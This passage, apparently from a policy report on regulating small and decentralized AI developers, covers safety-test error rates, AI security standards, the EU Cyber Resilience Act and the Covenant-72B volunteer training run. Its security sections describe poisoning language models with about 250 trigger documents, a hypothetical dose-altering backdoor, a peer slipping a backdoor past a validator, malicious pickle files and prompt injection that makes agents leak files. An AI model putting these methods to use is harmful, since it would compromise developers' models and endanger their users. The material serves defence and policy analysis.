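More than 98% of the developers whose models failed would have done nothing dangerous. If the law instead covered only 730 derivatives, chosen because of the subject of their training data or a jump in their scores, and 40 of them were dangerous, the same test would flag 36 dangerous models and about 35 harmless ones. An official could examine these 71 models properly before restricting any.

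These error rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Evaluators could start by testing the same models without seeing one another's results, to see how often they agree. They would also need to compare test scores with what people using the models achieve in laboratory or hacking trials. If the scores predicted those results and false alarms were rare, a government could reasonably make the test compulsory for anyone publishing a model close to the best open-weight ones, and for people modifying models in hazardous fields. Until then, it could require those developers to run the test and report the score, with no pass mark, which would cost them little and supply most of the missing data.

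## Security standards a small team can meet

The dosing company's test results apply only to the file of weights it tested. A good score on 300 questions gives no protection if an intruder replaces that file or copies the questions that carers type in. Safety testing checks for harm a model might do when it works as its developer built it, while security protects the model, its data and its users from tampering and break-ins.

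### How attackers get in

An attacker can plant text where developers collect training data, often to create a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680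 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.00016%

A share of 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents. One person could put 250 online.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which matters more to most small developers. The researchers trained one of Meta's Llama models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. If the dosing company bought 5,000 sample answers from a dishonest contractor, the contractor could include some that recommend ten times the right dose whenever a particular brand name appears. The company's safety test would miss this unless a question used that name.

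Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and more complicated behaviour may take more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the main training run survives the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Another of their backdoors, which made a model switch to German, gradually weakened with further training on clean data. The experiments are good evidence that larger models are no harder to poison, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but they don't show that anyone could do this to a finished product.

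Downloading a model can be risky even if its training data were clean. Many developers save models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add any command to them. The computer runs that command as soon as someone loads the file. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes three months of scanning a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese company Ant Group. The scanner found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. That is roughly one model in 7,000, but the scanner could find only the kinds of attack it was built to detect, and more than 55% of all the models used pickle-based formats. Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores only numbers and a description of them.

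The software around a model can also be malicious. A typical AI project relies on dozens of free packages, which rely on others. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular program for training models. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux could get the fake component, which sent their private keys and other files to the attacker.

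Anyone with a developer's access token can act as that developer. In 2023 the security firm Lasso found more than 1,500 working Hugging Face tokens in public code. Several hundred let the holder change the owner's models, so a thief could have replaced a popular model with a malicious one under a trusted name.

Agents give attackers another way in through indirect prompt injection, where an email or web page contains text that a model treats as an instruction. According to the law firm CMS's *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*, this can make the model leak data or use its tools in unintended ways. An agent that can only read one folder can't do much damage, but if it also holds the publishing token, it could replace the company's product.

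### Standards for AI security

The British government published a voluntary code on these threats, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Government publishes new AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and implementation guide*, 2025). The code covers a system from design to disposal. The government's accompanying *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is for independent developers, small firms and charities as well as large companies, and they may use solutions other than the ones it suggests.

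ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. The specification has 13 principles and 72 more specific ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In December 2025 ETSI adopted a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard covers individuals who create or adapt a model, including an open-source one, but not academics whose systems are never used outside the laboratory.

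The ETSI standard seldom specifies how much security is enough. For example, one provision requires developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks. Nobody who publishes a model's weights could honestly claim to fully meet it, because the Financial Times removed a Llama model's safeguards in under ten minutes. ETSI accepts that some of its provisions are less applicable to open-source models.

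In July 2024, NIST published an AI profile that adds to its general advice on writing secure software. Its recommendations include checking training data for signs of poisoning and protecting weights from unauthorised access. The profile is voluntary and doesn't cover running a finished system. It rates each task as high, medium or low priority, which is useful to a team that can't do everything.

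### Signing a model

ETSI requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, for each model component they release. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a user can recalculate it after downloading and check that it matches the published one. But an attacker who takes over the developer's account can replace both the model and the hash published beside it.

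A digital signature lets users detect whether someone has replaced a model's files. The developer's software hashes every file, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a private key that the developer stores separately from the upload token. Users check the signature with the matching public key. A thief who has only the upload token can replace the files but can't produce a valid signature for them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models in April 2025.

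Signing shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. If the dosing company trained its model on the contractor's poisoned answers without noticing, its signature on the model would still be valid.

### What three people can do in a week

Three people working 40 hours each have 120 hours in total. The table gives rough estimates for a team that fine-tunes one model and sells one product.

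| ETSI requirement | Hours |
|---|---|
| List all models, datasets, software and credentials | 6 |
| Limit what each person, program and agent can reach | 12 |
| Keep training and development apart from the live product | 16 |
| Record where the fine-tuning data came from, and when | 10 |
| Publish hashes of the model files | 2 |
| Publish a policy and an address for reporting security flaws | 3 |
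| Work out the likely attacks and what to do about them | 12 |
| Write and rehearse a plan for incidents and recovery | 14 |
| Test the downloaded model again before building on it | 20 |
| Total | 95 |

This would cost 5,700 dollars at the 60 dollars an hour used earlier for staff time. The team can record only its own data, because it usually can't find out what the upstream developer trained on.

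Other requirements are hard to meet without a security department. ETSI requires regularly updated security training for each role, checks on every outside supplier, and logs of what users and the system do. It recommends analysing those logs for signs of intrusion or unexpected changes in behaviour, and having independent specialists test the system. The team could hire a specialist for a week for 4,800 dollars, at 120 dollars an hour. It could also set up automatic alerts, but it couldn't have someone awake to respond every night.

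### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The code, the standard and the profile are voluntary, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding. It covers most software and hardware that connects to a device or network. It is separate from the AI Act's security duties, which apply mainly to high-risk systems and models with systemic risk.

A manufacturer under the Act is anyone who develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. A startup that sells an installable writing assistant built on a fine-tuned Qwen model would be a manufacturer. The Act has no size threshold, but it covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own security rules, so it probably doesn't apply to the dosing company.

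The European Commission published guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that software that users only access remotely is usually outside the Act. A startup could therefore avoid the Act's duties by offering its assistant only through a website.

| Developer | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model for free | Outside it |
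| Company that offers a chatbot only through a website | Usually outside it |
| Foundation that maintains free software used in commercial products | Open-source steward |
| Company with a paid version and a free open-source version | Manufacturer of the paid one, steward of the free one |
| Company that sells installable software containing a model | Manufacturer |

The manufacturer's duties don't apply to free and open-source software that nobody makes money from. People who contribute code but don't control releases aren't responsible either. According to Orrick, a donation link or the option to buy support separately doesn't make a project commercial. Requiring users' personal data can make it commercial, unless the developer uses the data only to improve security or compatibility.

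These rules don't fit AI models well. The European Union defines software as computer code, so a file of weights on its own may not qualify as software. The exemption also requires openly shared source code and a licence that allows anyone to use and modify the software. It isn't clear what counts as a model's source code, or whether publishing the weights without the training data would be enough.

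CMS considers fine-tuning a strong sign of a "substantial modification", which can make the modifier a manufacturer. That seems too broad, because a modification is substantial only if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose, and many fine-tuning runs do neither. Modifiers also count as manufacturers only if they supply the result commercially. Their duties then cover only the part they changed, unless the change affects the security of the whole product.

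Stewards are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. They must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. If they help to develop the software, they must report attacks that exploit flaws in it. They must also report serious incidents on the systems they provide for its development. Authorities can't fine them under the Act.

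### Reporting since September 2026, full duties from December 2027

The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is then due a month after the fuller details.

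The reporting duty covers older products, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports, but Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that companies don't have to search their old products for flaws. Firms with fewer than 50 staff that meet the EU's financial limits can be fined for missing the later deadlines, but not the 24-hour one.

A flaw counts as actively exploited only if a malicious person has used it in a system without its owner's permission. This covers an attacker who hides instructions in a document and makes a writing assistant send out the owner's files, but not a user who tricks the assistant on their own computer into answering a forbidden question.

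The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, list its software components, test it regularly, and go through a conformity assessment before selling it. It must provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Even at two hours a week, this work would take 520 hours over five years and cost about 31,000 dollars, more than five times the cost of the initial week. A manufacturer can limit the work by supporting only the latest version, provided customers can move to it at no cost.

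Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. This could be a problem for agents, because prompt injection is known and has no complete fix. Orrick reads the guidance to mean that a manufacturer may have to change a product's functions or purpose if it can't otherwise deal with a risk. For example, the startup might have to stop its assistant from sending files without the user's approval.

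These duties apply to products already on the market in December 2027 only if someone later modifies them substantially. Small manufacturers have little official help so far. Two days after the reporting duty began, Fermigier (2026) wrote in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the EU had not yet published any harmonised standard for the Act or set up the planned scheme for certifying the security of open-source software.

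### Who needs to protect weights from theft

A startup that trains its own model and sells access to it has two reasons to keep the weights secret. They are its main asset, and a thief could use them to run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. If the model had dangerous abilities, the theft of the weights could do as much harm as publishing them.

A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes

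140 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds

or about 19 minutes. If the startup limits outgoing traffic from that server to 10 megabits per second, which is still plenty for sending text, the copy takes 31 hours and someone has a chance to notice. A patient thief could compress the file or copy it slowly. RAND described five levels of protection for weights in 2024, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable governments. A team of three might manage the lower two.

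A project has no reason to keep its weights secret once it has published them, and ETSI requires protection only for weights that could be confidential. The project still needs to protect the integrity of its files, so that users get the model it released. Before publication, it needs secrecy too, especially if it is still testing the model or has decided the model is too dangerous to release. A downstream developer has less to lose from theft, because most of its model's capabilities come from a base model that anyone can download.

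### Where to spend the first hours

The controls below are ordered by a judgement of how much harm each could prevent for the time it takes, because no experiment has compared them. Together they take a team of three about 14 hours.

1. **Require a second step at login (2 hours).** Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that this reduced the risk of someone taking over an account on the company's Azure service by more than 99%. Microsoft sells such protection, and people who turn it on may be more careful anyway, but no other control here has evidence this strong.

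2. **Refuse model files that can run code (1 hour).** Of the 91 malicious models in *Models Are Codes*, 76 used pickle formats and the other 15 used a feature of the Keras software that also runs code. A team that loaded only safetensors files, and never ran code supplied with a model, would have avoided all of them.

3. **Delete stray access tokens and restrict the rest (4 hours).** Lasso's search shows that tokens leak often. Nobody has measured how many attacks restricted tokens prevent, but a token that only allows reading can't overwrite a model, whether a thief or a misled agent holds it.

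4. **Fix software versions and wait a week before updating (3 hours).** This would have avoided the malicious PyTorch component, which was available for five days. Urgent security fixes are an exception, because waiting for those leaves a known flaw open.

5. **Sign each release (2 hours).** A signature protects only users who check it, and there is no good count of how many do.

6. **Read 300 fine-tuning examples chosen at random (2 hours).** As with the dosing company's 300 test questions, a sample of this size is about 95% likely to include at least one bad example if 1% of them are poisoned. The reader still has to recognise it, which is easier with a wrong dose than with a subtle bias. This control comes last because there is little evidence so far that attackers poison small developers' fine-tuning data.

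## Who answers for a model trained by a network of volunteers

Safety tests, security rules and lawsuits all depend on someone being responsible for a model. Covenant-72B, a language model published in March 2026, had at least 70 contributors, who could join or leave its training without anyone's permission. A company, Covenant AI, organised the run. The contributors worked through Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers), and earned digital tokens, so they were not strictly volunteers.

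### How the network trained Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a cycle that lasted about 21 minutes and ran 6,190 times:

1. Each contributor, or peer, starts with the same copy of the whole model and trains it for 20 minutes on its own share of the text.
2. The peer works out how its copy has changed and compresses the changes into an update.
3. It uploads the update to its own storage account at the internet company Cloudflare, where the other peers can read it.
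4. A validator, which is a program that scores updates, selects up to 20 of them.
5. Every peer downloads the selected updates and applies their average, which makes all the copies identical again.

Without compression, the updates would be far too large for ordinary internet connections. For every 4,096 numbers in the model, a peer sends only the 64 largest changes. Each change takes two bits for its rough size and 12 for its position, while an uncompressed update would spend 32 bits on every number:

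(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The update is 146 times smaller, and the exchange takes about 70 seconds. The peer keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes.

The validator's main test is whether an update is useful. It measures the model's loss, meaning how badly the model predicts the next token, on a small sample of text before and after applying the update:

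score = loss before − loss after

The software also checks that peers do their own work. If a peer's update improves predictions on random text more than on the text assigned to that peer, the peer gets a negative score, because it may have copied another peer's update. The software rescales unusually large updates so no single peer can dominate the average.

None of these checks measures whether the model is safe. An update that teaches the model about pathogens scores well if it improves prediction. A dishonest peer might also plant a backdoor. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) were enough to do this. A Covenant-72B peer trained on 11.8 million tokens in each round, so it could include all 250 documents in one round as less than 4% of its text. The validator would be unlikely to detect the backdoor unless its sample contained the trigger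 phrase. Nobody has shown that this attack works in such a network, where averaging and compression might weaken the backdoor.

Lidin and colleagues report no safety evaluation of the model. They tested the basic version on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and a chat version on 13, which also covered mathematics and following instructions. They don't report whether the chat version refuses dangerous requests or how much information about weapons it can provide.

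### Size and hardware

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is nearly five times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, but 1/21 of its threshold for systemic risk and about 1/210 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws.

The peers did not use home computers. Each one needed at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia chips built for data centres. The training rounds add up to about 91 days. Even at the two dollars per chip-hour used earlier, which is cheap for a B200, renting eight chips for that long would cost

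8 × 24 × 91 × 2 ≈ 35,000 dollars

People with gaming computers can take part only if the software splits the model into pieces, as it did for Pluralis-8B. That training run used about 18 times less compute.

The model was not powerful by 2026 standards. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) suggested it might be "a bit old fashioned", and it scored close to a Llama model of similar size that Meta released in 2023. Much better open-weight models were already available, so skipping the safety tests probably did little harm this time.

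Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If compute grew 20-fold in a year from Covenant-72B's level, a decentralized run would use close to 10²⁵ FLOP by about March 2027.

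It is less certain that a network could find enough computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was the largest of its kind. At its peak it had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, according to Epoch AI. Such a run would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but not the American threshold. The equipment behind Bitcoin cost around 30 billion dollars, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI still thinks these networks are unlikely to match the leading companies' computing power this decade. Adding peers also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a network of 10,000 machines or clusters would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

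Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest model that strangers have trained from scratch on pooled computers. There has been a bigger open project, but it relied on one donor. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on computing power given by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December:

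6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Outsiders can follow the training live, but a regulator could send questions directly to Open Athena.

A network can also start from an existing model. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further in reasoning. Kryś and colleagues consider this later stage of training particularly well suited to scattered computers. A network that trained one of the best open-weight models to attack computer systems could produce a much more dangerous model than Covenant-72B while using far less compute.

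### Who is the provider?

The EU's AI Act places its duties for models on the provider. When a collaborative or consortium publishes a model that different people or organisations developed for it, the European Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but might be the group itself, depending on the case.

Covenant AI is the obvious candidate to answer for Covenant-72B, because it made training decisions as well as administering the project. When fewer peers joined than expected, its team slowed the planned decline in the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. It adjusted the training again when progress stalled near the end. It then made the chat version without the network and published both versions under an open licence.

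The other participants are less likely to count as providers. The validator only scored updates, and Bittensor supplied the ledger and the payment system. Each peer contributed some of the training but didn't publish the model under its own name. A peer that published its copy as its own product might become a provider too.

If Covenant AI is the provider and qualifies for the open-source exemption, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A company whose contributors earn tradable tokens would find it hard to argue that it was pursuing a hobby. But even a clearly identified provider would have no duty to test this model for dangerous abilities, because the model was trained with too little compute for that duty to apply.

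Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and the project that replaced it is harder to classify. *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' Hugging Face page for the model, describes a 70-day competition. Anyone could take the current best model, train it however they liked and enter the result as a challenger, which took the lead if it predicted text better by a set margin. After 2,163 contests and 203 changes of leader, the organisers chose the 191st winner as the best.

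That model has 8.6 billion parameters but beats Covenant-72B on average across 11 benchmarks. Its page warns that "no safety alignment is documented". It also doesn't identify the 12 datasets used in the competition. The page names four authors, among them Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, so a regulator would know whom to ask first. The organisers arguably had the model developed for them, which would make them the provider. However, they may not know how much compute went into it, since contestants chose their own data and hardware. The model would be above the EU's general-purpose line if its successive versions had trained on more than

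10²³ ÷ (6 × 8.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 trillion tokens

and the page gives no total. The Commission's one-third rule for modifiers doesn't help either, because it provides no way to add up the contestants' successive changes.

### Finding a run and stopping it

Kryś and colleagues distinguish decentralised training, which has no central coordinator, from distributed training, in which one organisation uses several data centres far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Covenant-72B falls between the two, because a community supplied the computers and a company coordinated them.

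The distinction matters because a distributed run still has an owner who can receive an order. However, it may be harder to detect than a run in one place. A company that wanted to avoid a compute threshold could split its training among several cloud providers, so that none of them saw the full amount of computing. Investigators could look for data passing between the sites, but Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and a company trying to avoid detection could exchange it less often. Cloud providers would have to share information to detect the split training.

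A public network is easier to notice because it has to advertise for contributors, but it is hard to find out who they are. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants by their Bittensor identification numbers, but those numbers can change owners. Cloudflare may know more, since every participant needed a storage account there.

Thresholds that apply to developers also work poorly for networks. Suppose 1,000 peers together train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each uses only 2 × 10²³, so none has used enough to be a frontier developer under California law. A court might decide that the coordinator had "used" the peers' computers, but the law doesn't settle this. The EU avoids this problem by counting all the compute that went into the model, whoever owned the machines, but it still needs a provider to hold responsible.

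A training run is hardest to stop when the peers hold complete copies of the model, as they did for Covenant-72B. The network used the work of 17 peers in an average round but kept about 24 active, so losing one hardly mattered. If a regulator had ordered Covenant AI to stop halfway, any peer could have kept the half-trained model and found others to continue training it. The company also could not have kept the finished weights secret after a bad safety test, because the peers already had them.

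Pluralis-8B would have been easier to stop, because contributors could join only the middle stages of the model and only the company's own machines averaged their weights. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", but they want future versions to work without central control. They also want to make it impossible for anyone to extract the full weights from the network. This could improve safety by preventing people from copying the model and removing its safeguards, but it could also prevent outside testers from inspecting the weights. If no company ran the network, there might be nobody to carry out a shutdown order.

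Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor gives some idea of how much control people have over a supposedly ownerless network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people managed the keys for approving upgrades to Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Steeves controlled the network and had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's projects. Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

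Both men have an interest in the dispute, so it's hard to know who is right. If Dare is right, a regulator could order one person to cut off payments to a dangerous project. Even if Steeves is right, the holders of the upgrade keys might still be able to change the software. But removing one coordinator doesn't end a project. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports that within four days of the split, Steeves had rebuilt the training scheme under the name Teutonic and was promising a trillion-parameter model.

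### Are the members liable as partners?

An injured person might try to sue the network's members. Under American state law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are generally partners, even if they never intended to form a partnership. Each partner is personally liable for all of the business's debts. Courts have begun to apply this rule to blockchain organisations, often called DAOs, whose members vote with tokens.

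A hacker tricked a developer at a cryptocurrency lending project and stole about $55 million. Users sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. In March 2023 a federal court in California let them proceed against holders of the project's voting tokens, because the users had plausibly alleged that those holders were partners.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, another federal court in California extended this to investors. In November 2024 it refused to dismiss claims against three investment firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, because the plaintiff alleged they had helped run the project. It dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, whose alleged involvement was too slight.

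In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the US commodities regulator instead sued the organisation itself. It delivered the lawsuit partly through the help chat on the project's website. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay about $644,000 and shut down the site.

These decisions are weaker than they may sound. In the first two, the courts assumed that the plaintiffs' account was true and decided only that the cases could continue. In the third, no one argued the other side. None of the three involved an AI model. Still, they suggest that calling a project decentralised won't, by itself, protect the people who run it.

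A peer that helped train Covenant-72B has a better defence against being treated as a partner than an investor who votes. Partnership law generally distinguishes owners who share in a business's profits from people who are paid for a service, and a peer that supplies chips in return for tokens looks more like a contractor. The defence is weaker if the peer also holds many tokens and votes on how the network operates. An unpaid volunteer in a non-profit project is probably not a partner.

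Partnership liability would give victims someone to collect from, but it could be very harsh. If a court treated a university that lent eight chips for a week as a partner, the university might have to pay for all the harm the model caused. Since 2024, Wyoming has allowed a network with at least 100 members to organise as a non-profit association, whose members aren't personally liable for its debts. A victim could then collect only from the network's own funds, which might be small.

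### Who could carry a duty

| Who | What they could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Filter the training data, test the model during training, stop the run | Cannot delete the peers' copies |
| Whoever runs the validator | Run safety tests between rounds and reject further updates after a bad result | Peers can switch to another validator |
| Each peer | Withdraw its computers and keep records of its training data | Another peer takes its place |
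| People who approve the blockchain's upgrades | Possibly stop payments to a project | Their power is disputed |
| Token holders with votes | Vote for safety rules and pay compensation | Often anonymous and spread across many countries |
| Storage and cloud companies | Identify customers and close accounts | Cannot tell what the model can do |
| Hosting platform | Check the finished model before listing it | The peers may already have it |

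The coordinator, when there is one, is the best party to hold responsible. It is usually easy to find, and it makes the important decisions before training starts. Covenant AI stored the training text in advance and assigned it to the peers, so it could have removed dangerous biology documents first. The filter described earlier cost about $5,800 for 550 billion tokens. At that rate, filtering Covenant-72B's text would have cost about $11,600. The validator checked that peers trained on their assigned text, which would have discouraged them from ignoring the filtered version, although a determined peer could still have mixed in some of its own documents.

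Filtering is also more useful here than a test at the end, because it still works when 70 people hold the weights. The coordinator could add tests during training. Ten tests spread evenly over the run would have come about every nine days and cost 5,000 dollars in total if a shared testing service charged 500 dollars each. After a bad result, the coordinator couldn't recall the copies that peers already had, but stopping the training then could keep the model from becoming more capable.

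Putting the test into the validator could be stronger, because peers would stop earning tokens once the model failed. But a test of dangerous knowledge works best if the questions are secret, which conflicts with these networks' aim of letting participants trust the scoring without trusting whoever runs it. An outside body could hold the questions and publish only the result, but the network would then depend on that body.

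If a project has no coordinator, the most realistic targets for regulators are storage and cloud companies and hosting platforms. These companies could slow a project like Covenant-72B, which needed data-centre chips and Cloudflare accounts. They would have less influence over a network of home computers that exchanged updates directly. No network has yet trained a highly capable model that way, so regulators still have time to find out whether a duty on coordinators works. Regulators could begin by asking the organisers of the next large run to publish their data filter and test results before the first peer joins.
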